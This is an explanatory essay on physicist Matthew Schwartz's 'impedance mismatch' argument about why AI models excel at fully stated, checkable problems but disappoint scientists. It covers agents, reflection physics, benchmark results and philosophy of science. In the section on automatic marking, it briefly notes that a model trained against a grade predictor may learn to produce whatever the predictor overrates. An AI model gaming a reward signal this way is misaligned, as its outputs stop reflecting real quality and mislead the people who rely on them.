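# Schwartz's "impedance mismatch" argument about AI in scientific research

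## What Schwartz argued, and the physics term behind it

Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard University, proposed the "impedance mismatch" argument to explain why AI models that solve famous open problems often disappoint scientists who try to use them in their own research. He made the argument in *Claude-shaped science*, a guest essay published on 1 October 2026 on the website of Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude. In physics, two connected systems have an impedance mismatch when they differ in how strongly they resist being driven, and this difference reflects part of the energy sent from one to the other. Schwartz uses the term for the gap between what scientists ask of AI models and what the models do well.

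Schwartz works on quantum field theory, the branch of physics that deals with elementary particles and their interactions. The Aspen Center for Physics' *Meet Our Physicists* lists him as a leader of the US National Science Foundation's institute for AI and fundamental interactions, and as the author of a textbook used in classrooms around the world. He started using AI early for a theorist. *Vibe physics*, an earlier essay he wrote for Anthropic in March 2026, dates his first paper using modern machine learning to 2016. He is also optimistic about AI. He spoke to early-career physicists at the American Physical Society's 2026 summit in Denver, after two researchers from US national laboratories had described AI's fast progress on specialised tasks. Physics World reported that Schwartz took his optimism "far further".

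Schwartz had ties to Anthropic when he wrote the essay. On the day it appeared, he released BootLoops, a free toolkit of exact-calculation programs that a language model operates. The paper describing the toolkit, *BootLoops* (Schwartz, 2026), states that Anthropic funded the project, but that it is not an official Anthropic project and the company does not endorse the results. A week earlier, *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026) had disclosed that Schwartz worked on the economics project as a contractor for Anthropic.

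These ties are a reason to discount his praise of Claude somewhat. They are less of a reason to doubt his argument, which starts from a complaint about products like Claude and doesn't depend on which company built the model. Still, he concludes that scientists who find the product disappointing should use it differently, which suits a company that sells models.

The essay opens with the puzzle Schwartz wants to solve. He writes that everyone notices the models seem smarter, and anyone who follows the trend lines can talk confidently about AI revolutionising science, yet academic scientists who try the models in their own work "often feel a disconnect". He links to public evidence of the models' progress, such as OpenAI's announcement that one of its models had disproved a conjecture in discrete geometry. His evidence for the disconnect is a report of common experience, which is weaker, though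 he talks to a lot of physicists about this very subject.

### Models, agents and harnesses

The essay opens with the words "Agentic AI", and readers need to know what an agent is to follow the argument. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) defines a large language model as a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or fragment of a word. On its own, such a model only produces text.

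A language model becomes an agent when another program acts on the text it writes. The model names an action, such as running a script, in a prescribed format. That program carries out the action and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then produces its next step. Schwartz describes this as a loop in which the model issues commands that execute programs and then reads their output. An agent can therefore carry out a long calculation, and try something else if a program crashes, without a person typing each instruction.

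The program that runs the loop is the harness. Some writers use the word for every part of the system except the model, and Schwartz uses it for "the layer of software through which a model is operated". Here it means that software and the model's standing instructions. Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, is a harness, and so is BootLoops. The model usually runs on its provider's servers, while the harness runs somewhere else.

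The model in such an agent keeps no context from one run to the next, as *Inference after coding agents* points out. If someone restarts it in a fresh copy of the same workspace, it has those files and instructions but no memory of last week. A graduate student who has spent a year on a problem, by contrast, remembers that work. In BootLoops, Schwartz notes, the model's weights (the numbers that are set in training and determine how it responds) never change, and any improvement from one problem to the next is in the toolkit and its documentation.

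### The argument in steps

One could answer the puzzle by dismissing the famous results as hype, or by blaming scientists who have not learned to use the tools. Schwartz's own answer appears in a detailed Chinese account of the essay, DeepTech's *哈佛物理教授用Claude三个月横扫18个领域36个难题后，他总结出了一套可复现的AI科研框架* (2026). In that account, he holds that Claude and OpenAI's GPT models really are good at science but are not scientists, and that it is better to look for problems that suit them than to force them to think and work as human researchers do. Together with his other writing from 2026, this gives an argument in five steps:

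1. Language models do very well on problems whose statement is complete and whose answer someone can test cheaply and decisively.
2. Most scientific research does not start from a problem in that form.
3. Scientists nevertheless approach a model as they would a human colleague, with a loosely posed question and the expectation that the model will see what they are after.
4. So much of what the models can do never reaches the science.
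5. The sensible response is to change how scientists and models are joined, and to stop expecting the model to behave like a scientist.

The first two steps are the premises, and both were already in the March essay. Schwartz wrote there that AI might suit physics problems in which "the conceptual framework is established and the goal well-defined". He contrasted these with the work of advanced graduate students, who have to choose a direction, decide which approximations matter and sometimes realise that the original question was wrong.

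Step 3 is a claim about how people behave, and it has the least support of the five. Schwartz's own practice fits it: in the March experiment he supervised Claude through a calculation much as he would a second-year student. So do the AI products he lists that promise autonomous research from hypothesis to finished paper, though he finds their successes "a bit forced" because their builders run hundreds or thousands of trials and call the best one interesting. Sakana AI's AI Scientist, Google's AI co-scientist and the Autoscience Institute's Carl are even named like colleagues. But none of this establishes that most working scientists treat a model as a colleague, and step 3 doesn't cover those who don't, such as a biologist who uses one only to write plotting scripts.

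Step 4 follows from the first three if "much" stays vague. If models are strong on one kind of problem and people mostly bring them another kind, some ability goes unused, but the premises aren't enough to work out how much.

Step 5 also depends on there being enough worthwhile problems in the form that suits the models. If there were only a handful, matching scientists to models would be efficient but nearly pointless, and it would be wiser to wait for better models. Schwartz is confident that there are enough, and argues in the conclusion to *BootLoops* that the combinations of a method from one field with a question from another are enormous in number and largely unexplored, because in many cases hardly anyone knows both fields. It is plausible that so many such problems exist, but how many of them anyone cares about remains open. Anthropic concedes in its own summary of the essay that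 the first connections Claude found were often correct but "scientifically unremarkable", until specialists redirected the work.

In March Schwartz estimated that Claude had made his research ten times faster, and he called language models "profoundly creative". But he found that they lacked "taste", by which he meant a sense of which research directions might lead somewhere.

He also does not argue that the gap is permanent. He estimated by "blunt extrapolation" that models would reach the level of a new PhD or a postdoctoral researcher around March 2027, and he imagined AI outperforming people in every domain within about ten years. The October essay is similarly limited to current models. The summary at the head of Schwartz's essay describes Claude-shaped problems as those "best suited to the capabilities of the current generation of LLM tools". A later generation could suit different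 problems, or so many kinds of problem that the term stops being useful.

But Schwartz's description of the models changed between the two essays. In March he compared them to graduate students, at first-year level around August 2025 and second-year level by December. On that view, a model that falls short today will be good enough once it becomes more able. If the problem is a mismatch, as he argued in October, a model could become far more able and still fit badly with the way scientists pose questions. The October description is better because it can explain why a model that settles problems that have defeated specialists for decades also needs constant supervision on an ordinary project. Second-year students don't usually settle such problems, so no single level of graduate school describes a model like this.

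### Impedance, reflection and matching

Impedance measures how strongly a system resists being driven by a wave or a current. The computer scientist W. Daniel Hillis, who proposed it as an idea that more people should know, used the car as an example in *Impedance Matching* (Hillis, 2017). An engine produces fast, fairly weak rotation, but the wheels need slow, strong rotation. If the two were connected directly, the engine would stall even though both work properly. The transmission converts one kind of rotation into the other. Hillis calls any part that does this job an impedance matcher, including the flare of a trumpet and the anti-reflective coating on a lens.

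When the energy travels as a wave, an impedance mismatch causes an echo. Hillis's example is a swimming pool, where the waves from a splash reach the wall, cannot pass their energy into it, and come back.

Electrical engineers can calculate exactly how much of a wave is reflected. A wave on a cable consists of a voltage and a current, and the cable's construction fixes the ratio between them. This ratio, measured in ohms, is the cable's characteristic impedance. On a 50-ohm cable, a 10-volt wave carries a current of 0.2 amperes and therefore 2 watts of power.

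Suppose this cable feeds a load of 200 ohms, which could be an antenna. At the load, the ratio of voltage to current has to be 200, and the arriving wave has a ratio of 50. The two can only be reconciled if a second wave starts at the joint and runs back along the cable. Call the impedance of the cable Z₁, that of the load Z₂, and the arriving voltage V. Let the returning wave have a voltage of Γ times V, where Γ (the Greek capital gamma) is the reflection coefficient. The two voltages add at the joint. The currents subtract, because the returning current flows the other way:

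voltage at the load = V(1 + Γ)

current at the load = V(1 − Γ)/Z₁

Dividing the first by the second has to give Z₂. Solving for Γ gives

Γ = (Z₂ − Z₁)/(Z₂ + Z₁)

Power on a given cable is proportional to the square of the voltage, so the reflected share of the power is Γ². With 50 and 200 ohms, Γ is 150/250, or 0.6, so the load reflects 36% of the power and absorbs the other 64%.

| Wave | Voltage | Current | Power |
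| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arriving on the 50-ohm cable | 10 V | 0.20 A | 2.00 W |
| Returning along the cable | 6 V | 0.12 A | 0.72 W |
| Delivered to the 200-ohm load | 16 V | 0.08 A | 1.28 W |

The load ends up with a higher voltage than the arriving wave had, but so little current goes with it that this is not a gain. No power is lost, since 0.72 and 1.28 watts add up to the original 2. The returning part of the wave can set up standing waves that damage components, according to *Impedance matching*, an overview from IEEE, the engineers' professional body.

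Two features of the formula matter for Schwartz's use of the term. First, swapping the impedances doesn't change the loss, so neither impedance causes it by itself. If a 200-ohm cable feeds a 50-ohm load, Γ becomes −0.6 and the returning wave is inverted, but Γ² is still 0.36. Second, the loss depends only on the ratio between the two impedances, here four to one, and it vanishes when they are equal.

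Second, the fraction of power lost does not depend on V. A 2,000-watt wave loses the same 36% at this joint as a 2-watt wave. A stronger source delivers more power in total, but it also loses more, without reducing the mismatch.

An engineer can fix the mismatch by inserting a matching section, here a piece of cable one quarter of a wavelength long with an impedance of 100 ohms, the square root of 50 × 200. The two new joints, 50 to 100 and 100 to 200, each have a reflection coefficient of one third. The wave that returns from the far joint has travelled a quarter of a wavelength out and another quarter back, so it arrives half a wavelength behind the first reflection, with its crests where the other has its troughs. Once one adds up all the smaller echoes inside the section, the two returning waves are exactly equal and opposite, so they cancel and all the power reaches the load (ignoring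 the small amount that a real cable turns into heat).

This works at the frequency the engineer cut the section for. At twice that frequency the section is half a wavelength long, the cancellation fails completely, and 36% of the power is reflected, the same as without the section.

Four to one is a mild mismatch compared with the one between air and water. A material's acoustic impedance is its density multiplied by the speed of sound in it, and water's is about 3,600 times that of air. With that ratio, the formula gives a Γ of about 0.9994. Sound in air that strikes a water surface head-on therefore passes only about 0.1% of its energy into the water, even though both air and water carry sound well.

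### From cables to research

Others had used the term outside engineering before Schwartz. Programmers have long used it for the difficulty of moving data between relational databases, which store data in tables, and object-oriented programs, which don't. Microsoft's *Microspeak* (2018) defines the company's even looser use of the term as "a mismatch between what you have and what you want". Schwartz's meaning is closer to the physics than Microsoft's. In DeepTech's account of the passage, two systems each run well separately, but when someone joins them without matching them, most of the energy put in at one end doesn't reach the other.

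The comparison is useful because it removes the question of blame. When a scientist gets little from a model, the scientist tends to conclude that the model is not much good, and an enthusiast that the scientist is not trying. Both can be wrong if the trouble is at the joint. The comparison also makes sense of the essay's opening puzzle, since the share lost at a joint does not depend on the strength of the source. Models could improve quickly, solve more famous problems every month, and still leave a working scientist feeling that most of this ability is going elsewhere.

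The analogy also divides the possible remedies into three kinds. The first is to change the model by training it to ask questions and recognise bad ones, which is roughly what the builders of autonomous AI scientists are trying to do. The second is to change what scientists bring to the model. The third is to leave both as they are and put something between them to match them, such as a harness or a person who knows the field and can restate its questions. Schwartz does the second and third. He looks for problems that suit the model, and he built BootLoops to help the model with them.

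The word "matching" tends to hide what is lost when scientists change what they bring. An engineer who replaces a 200-ohm antenna with a 50-ohm resistor gets a perfect match, but all the power goes into heating the resistor. Likewise, a scientist who drops the question that mattered for one the model can answer removes the mismatch without getting what he or she wanted. Impedance theory can't determine whether the substitute is worth having.

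The most obvious of the comparison's other failures is measurement. Nobody has measured the "impedance" of a research question or a language model, and it is not clear what the unit would be, so the claim that most of the energy is lost is not based on any figure. On a real cable it would be a strong claim, because one impedance has to be almost six times the other to reflect more than half the power. The 50-ohm and 200-ohm pair is well below that ratio. With models and scientists, "most" is an impression, and a reader who has had better luck with the tools can reasonably disagree.

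Unlike cables, models also change. Schwartz did the March essay's calculation with Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025. By the summer he was working with Claude Fable 5, according to DeepTech, and he credits Claude Fable 5.1 with help in writing the October paper. A way of working fitted to one model may suit its successor badly or no longer be needed, much as a quarter-wave section stops helping when the frequency changes. People change too. By March Schwartz was doing all of his research with language models, and someone with that much practice presumably asks for things differently from a colleague trying a model for the first time.

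A deeper problem is that the comparison assumes both sides work properly. Schwartz himself says that models lack taste, which is a missing ability rather than a mismatch. A model that cannot tell a promising question from a dull one has a defect for research purposes, and better coupling only works around it.

In principle, one can tell the two diagnoses apart by keeping the model fixed and changing only the kind of problem or the harness. If the results improve a lot, the model already had the ability and the mismatch was wasting it. Schwartz's own experience cannot settle this, because he changed his approach and his model in the same few months. His summer results with Fable 5 may owe a good deal to better-chosen problems, to the new model, or to both.

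## Why models do best on fully stated, checkable problems

There are good reasons, apart from Schwartz's own experience, to accept his first premise that language models do very well on complete, checkable problems. If a program can check answers, developers can use it to train a model, and users can use it to find a correct answer among the model's attempts, even when most of them are wrong.

### Automatic marking in training

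After a language model has learned to predict text, developers train it further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, and the developers adjust its weights to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. This requires a way to score each attempt. If the task is a sum with a known answer or code that must pass certain tests, a short script can score an attempt in a fraction of a second, so developers can run a huge number of attempts without paying anyone to read them.

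Nobody can write such a script for a research proposal. Developers can pay experts to grade proposals, or train a second model to predict the experts' grades. But experts are slow and often disagree, and a model trained against a predictor may learn to produce whatever the predictor overrates. It can also take a field ten years to find out whether a research direction was good, which is too long to wait for a score.

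Automatic marking has limits. If the model never solves a problem, there is no successful attempt to reinforce. A script that checks only the final answer will also reward a right answer reached by a bad argument. *PHYRD* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of derivations in theoretical physics, makes the similar point that, in testing, agreement between numbers doesn't establish that the argument behind them is valid.

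### Many attempts and one checker

Suppose a model has a probability p of solving a problem each time it tries, and that its attempts are independent. The probability that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 2% chance of answering correctly on each attempt, ten attempts give an 18% chance of at least one right answer, 50 give 64%, and 200 give about 98%. A user who can reliably check all 200 answers will therefore find a right one about 98% of the time, but a user who can't check them and picks one at random will be right only 2% of the time, the same as with a single attempt.

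Taking the most common of a model's answers to a problem can help if its mistakes are all different, but it fails if the model tends to make the same mistake, as people do with a trick question.

The arithmetic also shows why checks have to be quick and reliable. A script can check 200 answers with almost no effort. An expert who needs a day for each would spend most of a working year on them, and could probably have solved the problem sooner. Suppose instead that a quick check passes every right answer but also one wrong answer in ten. About four of the 200 answers are right, so the check passes those four and about 20 wrong ones, and only about 17% of the answers that pass are right. If the check passes just one wrong answer in 1,000, the figure is 95%.

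Assuming that attempts are independent overstates how much repeated attempts help. A model might average a 2% success rate by solving half the problems 4% of the time and never solving the other half, which require ideas it lacks. Two hundred attempts at each problem would then solve nearly all of the first half and none of the second, or about 50% of the total instead of 98%.

An agent can also run checks within a single attempt. If it gets each step of a 100-step calculation right 99% of the time, the whole calculation comes out right only 37% of the time. If it can test each step and redo a failed step once, a step stays wrong only one time in 10,000, and the whole calculation comes out right 99% of the time.

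### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematical proof suits this mechanism unusually well because a computer can check it. A proof checker such as Lean takes a theorem and its proof, both written in a formal language, and accepts the proof only if every step follows by fixed logical rules. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement is the theorem mathematicians had in mind, but the statement is usually much shorter than the proof.

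In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem with a million-dollar prize. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem asks whether a smooth flow can break down in a finite time. Guillen (2026) reports in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things* that the model found such a breakdown in three dimensions, with an outside force acting on the fluid. The day before OpenAI's announcement, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had announced a similar result, found with Levent Alpöge, for the related Euler equations. Guillen reports that Buckmaster also made serious allegations of misconduct by OpenAI. Whether or not the allegations are true, readers don't have to trust the company to accept the proof, because OpenAI also released a formal version.

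*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) lists a long-standing conjecture about percolation among the other open problems that AI agents have solved. In percolation on a grid of two or more dimensions, each link between neighbouring points is kept with some fixed probability. Above a critical probability, an infinite connected cluster appears. The conjecture was that no such cluster exists exactly at the critical value. This proof also has a version in Lean.

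The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, went from unproved to proved within a few months. In August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* described an advance by Claude on a related question and stressed that the hypothesis was no closer to a proof. By 4 December, *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026) listed proofs of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which includes the original as a special case, among recent AI results.

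### Fifty physics calculations

For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra and colleagues asked specialists in many areas of theoretical physics to contribute problems from current research. Each problem had to have no published solution and a known answer that was easy to verify but hard to guess. Many of the 50 problems they collected were variations on a calculation in one of the contributor's recent papers. One problem is to calculate a quantity in a model of black holes with four spacetime dimensions. The published calculation used five, and one of that paper's authors needed about a day to adapt it. Chandra and colleagues call these "turn-the-crank" problems, which extend a known result using known techniques.

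The organisers then turned the answers into numbers so that a program could mark them. For instance, one contributor asked for the rate at which hypothetical particles called axions turn into light in a solid. The organisers added a specific material and specific masses, and asked for two numbers. They ran five agents on every problem, once with web access and once without, and gave no hints.

| Agent | Solved with web access | Solved without web access | Total cost with web access |
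| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 49 of 50 | 46 of 50 | $116 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | 46 of 50 | 46 of 50 | $240 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash in Antigravity | 34 of 50 | 31 of 50 | $95 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in Codex | 27 of 50 | 25 of 50 | $37 |
| GLM 5.3 in Claude Code | 21 of 50 | 26 of 50 | flat-rate plan |

GPT-6 Astra's 49 answers cost an average of less than $3 per problem. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they checked with the specialists, the errors turned out to be in the specialists' own solutions. Such errors probably affect other tests too. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports an expert regrading of leading physics benchmarks, which revealed broken evaluations and scores close to the maximum. In February 2025, the models tested in *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (Chung, Gao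 and colleagues, 2025) did not solve most of its research-level problems.

Each agent had one attempt at each problem and never saw the answer key, though it could run its own checks along the way. GPT-6 Astra therefore has a very high success rate on problems of this kind even without picking the best of many attempts. Training on automatically marked problems is a likely reason, and so is memory. Several problems depend on formulas from specialist papers, and the agents did almost as well when they couldn't look them up. Chandra and colleagues think this suggests that the models have memorised much of the physics literature.

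*TheoPhysEval* used 50 problems with one run each, so small differences between agents mean little. The selection of problems is a bigger limitation. Contributors kept their important open problems for their own papers, as the organisers had advised, and some fields, such as quantum field theory, produce checkable calculations more easily than others. The results are strong evidence that models do very well on problems that fit Schwartz's description. The benchmark has no comparable set of loosely posed problems, so it can't show how much worse models do on those.

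### The nine-loop calculation

The most detailed test of the premise began in August 2026, when Matt von Hippel, a science writer and former theoretical physicist, challenged AI companies to solve one of the big open problems in his old field, scattering amplitudes. He set out the challenge in a blog post, *It Only Counts When AI Gets to My Field* (2026).

A scattering amplitude is a formula that physicists use to predict what happens when particles collide. They build it from successive corrections called loops. Each further loop makes the prediction more precise and the calculation much larger, and most calculations stop at two or three. One of von Hippel's problems was to find the amplitude for six particles to nine loops in N=4 super Yang–Mills theory. Physicists test new methods on this theory, which is a simplified relative of the theories that describe real particles. A team led by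 Lance Dixon, of Stanford University and the SLAC laboratory, had taken this calculation from three loops in 2011 to eight in 2023.

Von Hippel deliberately chose a problem that was hard to compute. In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, von Hippel (2026) explains that progress in mathematics comes from new ideas, and nobody knows how hard an idea is to find until someone has found it. The difficulty of a computation seemed more certain. He wrote on his blog that researchers could in principle solve any problem on his list with known methods and far more computing power. If an AI solved one on an academic's budget, it would have overcome a limit that everyone expected to hold.

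At the end of August, two physicists at Anthropic told him that Claude had done it. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 gives the fullest account of how in *Claude刷新物理学世界纪录！单挑基于杨振宁理论9圈难题* (2026). The physicists ran Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Science, Anthropic's system for researchers, and gave it a short prompt that stated the problem. They told it that they were going to bed and to keep working and report every four to six hours. It ran for several days.

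Claude used the bootstrap, a method that Dixon and his collaborators had developed. A physicist writes down every function that could appear in the answer, each with an unknown coefficient, instead of calculating the amplitude from its definition. Conditions that any correct answer must satisfy then rule out values of the coefficients until only one solution is left. 新智元 compares the process to sudoku.

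Claude did this in two ways. It applied the bootstrap directly to the amplitude, and it also found a simpler quantity, called a form factor, and converted it into the amplitude through a symmetry called antipodal duality, as Dixon's team had done at eight loops. At nine loops the form factor would have involved 1.85 million unknowns, too many to fit in memory. Claude used the duality to guess part of the answer and, with the help of other symmetries, reduced the unknowns to about 76,000. Guessing is fairly safe here because a wrong guess normally leaves the remaining conditions with no solution. The final result has more than 30 billion terms on just one slice of the amplitude, compared with 1.67 billion at eight loops.

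Each route cost $1,000 to $2,000 at ordinary customers' prices, mostly for running the model. On the direct route, the Python calculations cost about $100.

A single wrong sign could have ruined the result, and Dixon compared the calculation to building a house of cards. But there were good ways to check it. *仅用数天时间，大模型Claude完成散射振幅九圈计算* (张, 2026), in China's Science and Technology Daily, reported that the two routes agreed on all of the more than 100,000 nonzero coefficients. Dixon then spent two weeks verifying the result and confirmed it. Song He's group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences had obtained most of the same result with GPT-6 in a smaller role, and published its data eight days before Anthropic's announcement. By October, *Antipodal Self-Duality for Generalized Fishnets from Integrability* (2026) had cited both sets of data.

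Von Hippel had expected the problem to need a new technique that would avoid the heavy computation, but it didn't. In a second blog post, *It Got to My Field* (2026), he wrote that the problem had "a clear recipe", worked out over several papers, and was particularly easy to verify. The recipe was still difficult to carry out. He thought the result showed little about whether AI can make field-defining breakthroughs, but a lot about what a theoretical physicist with $1,000 to spare can now do. By comparison, he put the cost of the Navier–Stokes result at $15 million.

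He also offered the rule of thumb that if you can't solve a problem but think someone from another field or a better programmer could, AI probably can. He doesn't expect this to work for quantum gravity, where he thinks the question is which unwelcome consequences a physicist is willing to accept.

Anthropic paid von Hippel for his guest post, though he says the payment didn't change his message. He hasn't seen the logs of Claude's work. The claim that Claude needed almost no guidance therefore depends largely on Anthropic's word. Dixon could check the amplitude itself, so that result doesn't depend on Anthropic's word.

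### Work that no program can mark

Mathematics is Schwartz's best source of examples, but much of it can't be checked this way. Mathematicians also choose definitions, propose conjectures and explain why a result is true. Lean can check whether a theorem follows from a definition, but not whether the definition was worth making.

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, argued at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026 that mathematicians should ask about the goals and values of their field as well as how good AI will become, according to the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026). The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave one part of an interview with Tao the heading "AI makes papers richer and broader, but not deeper", and wrote in another heading that teams of humans and AI will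 dominate mathematics "for a lot longer".

In September Tao published essays by several other mathematicians on his blog. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Cohn (2026) argues that academic mathematics is about understanding and that answers are not its main value. Cohn doesn't think outsiders can ask the questions and leave mathematicians to supply the answers, because people who lack the understanding can't work out what they need to know. The same reasoning applies when a model supplies the answers.

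*We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians* (Sahai, 2026), published on the same blog nine days later, is harder to reconcile with the premise. Sahai writes that the AI systems he has worked with already produce "beautiful new ideas" and do far more than impressive calculations. If so, the models are more than fast calculators with a good memory.

But a model can have new ideas and still depend on checkable problems. When it searches for a proof, it can invent a definition or a strange intermediate step, and checking the proof shows whether the invention worked. No such test exists for a definition that mathematicians might adopt because it makes a subject clearer, or for a conjecture that might occupy them for 20 years. Sahai's observation therefore counts against a version of the premise in which models can only calculate, but Schwartz doesn't hold that version, since he also finds them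 creative.

A more serious difficulty is that checkability affects what people can learn about models as well as what models can do. When a model proves a famous conjecture, people can check the proof, but if it proposed an excellent research direction, nobody would know for years. AI companies also have good reason to announce results that are beyond dispute. Models' record may therefore look better on checkable problems partly because successes there are easier to recognize and more likely to be announced. The way models are trained suggests that much of the difference is real, but no experiment described here measures how much.

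### Whether a complete statement and a cheap check are separate conditions

Fully stated problems are often easy to check, but von Hippel treated the two conditions separately. He asked Anthropic to contact the scientists involved before it tried anything else on his list, partly to be sure it understood the problem correctly and partly to have a plan for verifying the result.

A problem can be fully stated and still be hard to check. One example is whether White wins at chess from the opening position if both sides play perfectly. The rules define the question completely, but if a model answered that the game is a draw, nobody could confirm it without working through an enormous tree of possible games. Two hundred attempts wouldn't help, because there are only three possible answers and no practical way to tell which is right.

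The one problem that no agent solved in *TheoPhysEval* is close to being incompletely stated. It gives a curve and asks for a differential equation of a certain type that produces it. A proposed equation can in principle be checked by solving it and comparing the result with the curve. But the solution depends on a play on the terms of the question, so an agent that reads them in the ordinary way will look for the wrong thing. Chandra and colleagues kept the problem because researchers do meet slightly imprecise data and sometimes have to bend a rule to find the physics behind it. The agents' failure is weak evidence about incomplete statements in general, because this is only one problem and its author knew something the agents didn't.

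A check can't make up for a badly stated problem, because it only tests an answer against the problem as written. After the final runs, Chandra and colleagues found two more problems whose conventions they hadn't fully specified, so a correct calculation could give more than one number. They changed the answer key to accept the choices the agents had made. An exact formula for an integral carries less of this risk because anyone can compare it digit by digit with a numerical value, provided the problem stated the right integral.

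## What research involves beyond solving a stated problem

Schwartz's second premise is that most scientific research doesn't start from a complete, checkable problem. Many scientists discover this as students. Martin A. Schwartz, in *The importance of stupidity in scientific research*, recalls that school and college science rewarded right answers on tests, while a PhD meant framing questions and designing experiments whose conclusions would convince people. (He is not the Harvard physicist.)

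### From the choice of a question to its value

In 1600 Johannes Kepler went to work for Tycho Brahe, who had the best records of planetary positions in Europe, and took on the orbit of Mars. The assignment was lucky because, of the planets Brahe could observe well, Mars has the orbit that differs most from a circle. With Venus, Kepler would probably have noticed nothing odd. The question "what is this planet's orbit?" does not show that the choice of planet matters. Research questions usually leave out why anyone wants the answer and what the field would do with it. Researchers can search the literature to check whether a question is new and run a pilot study to check whether it is feasible, but neither method can establish whether the question is worth several years of work.

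Scientists do ask AI for help at this stage. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academics using ChatGPT. The academics often asked the model to propose directions, but for specific research questions they usually supplied the idea themselves and asked the model to refine or evaluate it.

Researchers must next decide what counts as data. Kepler's best circular model of Mars missed some of Brahe's positions by 8 arcminutes, about a quarter of the width of the full Moon. He knew that Brahe's measurements were accurate to about 2 arcminutes, so he took the gap as real and gave up the circle. In older records, accurate only to about 10 arcminutes, the same gap would have been within the measurement error. Repeating a measurement helps check it, but someone still has to decide which instruments and people to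 trust.

Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, studied a decision of this kind by sending gravitational-wave physicists a paper in which a physics professor attacked the standard design of their detectors. One physicist admitted that "this man knows how to write a scientific paper", but they all chose to ignore it. Collins and Thorne list the reasons in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (2026). The physicists hadn't heard of the author or the journal, the journal's authors mostly cited one another, and the paper resembled other cranky attacks on relativity. A program could count how often the journal's authors cite one another, but it is hard to say what number should count against a paper.

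A researcher who uses an approximation has to decide how much error is acceptable, because the equation doesn't specify it. The textbook formula for the period of a pendulum assumes tiny swings. If the pendulum swings 10 degrees to each side, the true period is about 0.19% longer. That is fine for a classroom demonstration, but a clock built on the formula would lose almost three minutes a day. A physicist can check the size of the error by calculating the next correction, but whether the error matters depends on what the formula is used for.

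Sometimes the question itself is wrong, and this can be very hard to see. In 1846 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier proposed that an unseen planet was causing irregularities in the motion of Uranus, and observers in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of the position he calculated. In 1859 he applied similar reasoning to Mercury, whose orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. "Where is the planet that disturbs Mercury?" was a clear question with an obvious check, and some observers even reported seeing the planet. But the planet didn't exist, and Einstein explained the discrepancy in 1915 with a new theory of gravity. Nothing in the two problems had shown beforehand which one rested on a mistake. Failed searches weren't decisive either, because a small planet so close to the Sun would be hard to see.

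Judging whether an answer matters can take the longest. Kepler remained fond of his early, false theory that the five regular solids fix the spacing of the planets. The value of his law relating a planet's distance to its period became much clearer in 1687, 68 years after he published it, when Newton connected it to gravity. Scientists can't wait that long, so they rely on the reactions of people who know the field. Zinner (2026), in *The Grind Makes the Scientist*, reports that when Claude calls a result in Schwartz's field fantastic, Schwartz can tell whether it is, and often it isn't, but outside physics he needed specialists to tell him.

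### Simon's ill-structured problems

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, described such difficulties in general terms in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973). He listed the conditions a well-structured problem would have to meet. There must be a definite test for any proposed solution and a mechanical way to apply it. It must be possible to represent the starting point, the goal and every permitted move between them. If the problem involves acting on the world, the representation must match the laws of nature exactly. All of this must take only a practical amount of computation. A problem that fails any of these conditions is ill-structured to some degree.

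Simon regarded even a full game of chess as ill-structured under the last condition, because no player can search all of it. He thought there was no sharp border between well-structured and ill-structured problems.

His main example was an architect designing a house. The client's wishes don't define a house, and there is no test for the right one. The architect draws on memory and experience to divide the job into smaller problems, such as the heating or the roof, until each is definite enough to solve. While working on one, the architect discovers requirements nobody had mentioned. Each small problem may be well-structured even if the whole is not, and solutions that work separately may not fit together.

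Simon concluded that people rarely encounter problems that are already well-structured, and that they make problems well-structured by preparing them. If he was right, Schwartz's second premise is true but almost trivial, because it applies to engineering and cookery as much as to science. The useful question is how much preparation a problem needs and who can do it. A program could mark the physics problems in *TheoPhysEval*, for instance, only because specialists had chosen them and the organisers had added definite numbers.

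Simon thought that the methods AI researchers already had, combined with a large memory, could in principle handle ill-structured problems too, so his theory doesn't support the idea that machines can't do this preparation. On his view, a model that can't yet turn a vague question into a good one lacks knowledge and practice rather than a special human faculty.

### Kuhn's puzzles

The best reason to reject the second premise comes from Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science who wrote *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Kuhn argued that most scientists spend their careers on what he called normal science, in which they use a shared theory, methods and examples of good work to solve puzzles. They measure a known quantity more precisely, bring a prediction closer to observation, or extend the theory to a new case. A puzzle doesn't have to be important, but researchers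 must be confident that it has a solution, so the nine-loop calculation certainly qualifies, while curing cancer might not.

If most science is normal science, then most research starts from a fairly definite problem, and Schwartz is wrong about how much of it does. But researchers can be confident that a solution exists without having an easy way to recognise it. Le Verrier's search for a planet near Mercury was normal science, and his confidence that the planet existed was misplaced.

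Kuhn denied that scientists solve puzzles by following explicit rules. Physics students learn that force equals mass times acceleration, but the formula doesn't specify which force to use. It is the whole weight for a falling stone, but only the part of the weight that acts along the arc for a pendulum. Students work through many such cases until they can see a new problem as resembling an old one, and without that training the statement of the puzzle is incomplete.

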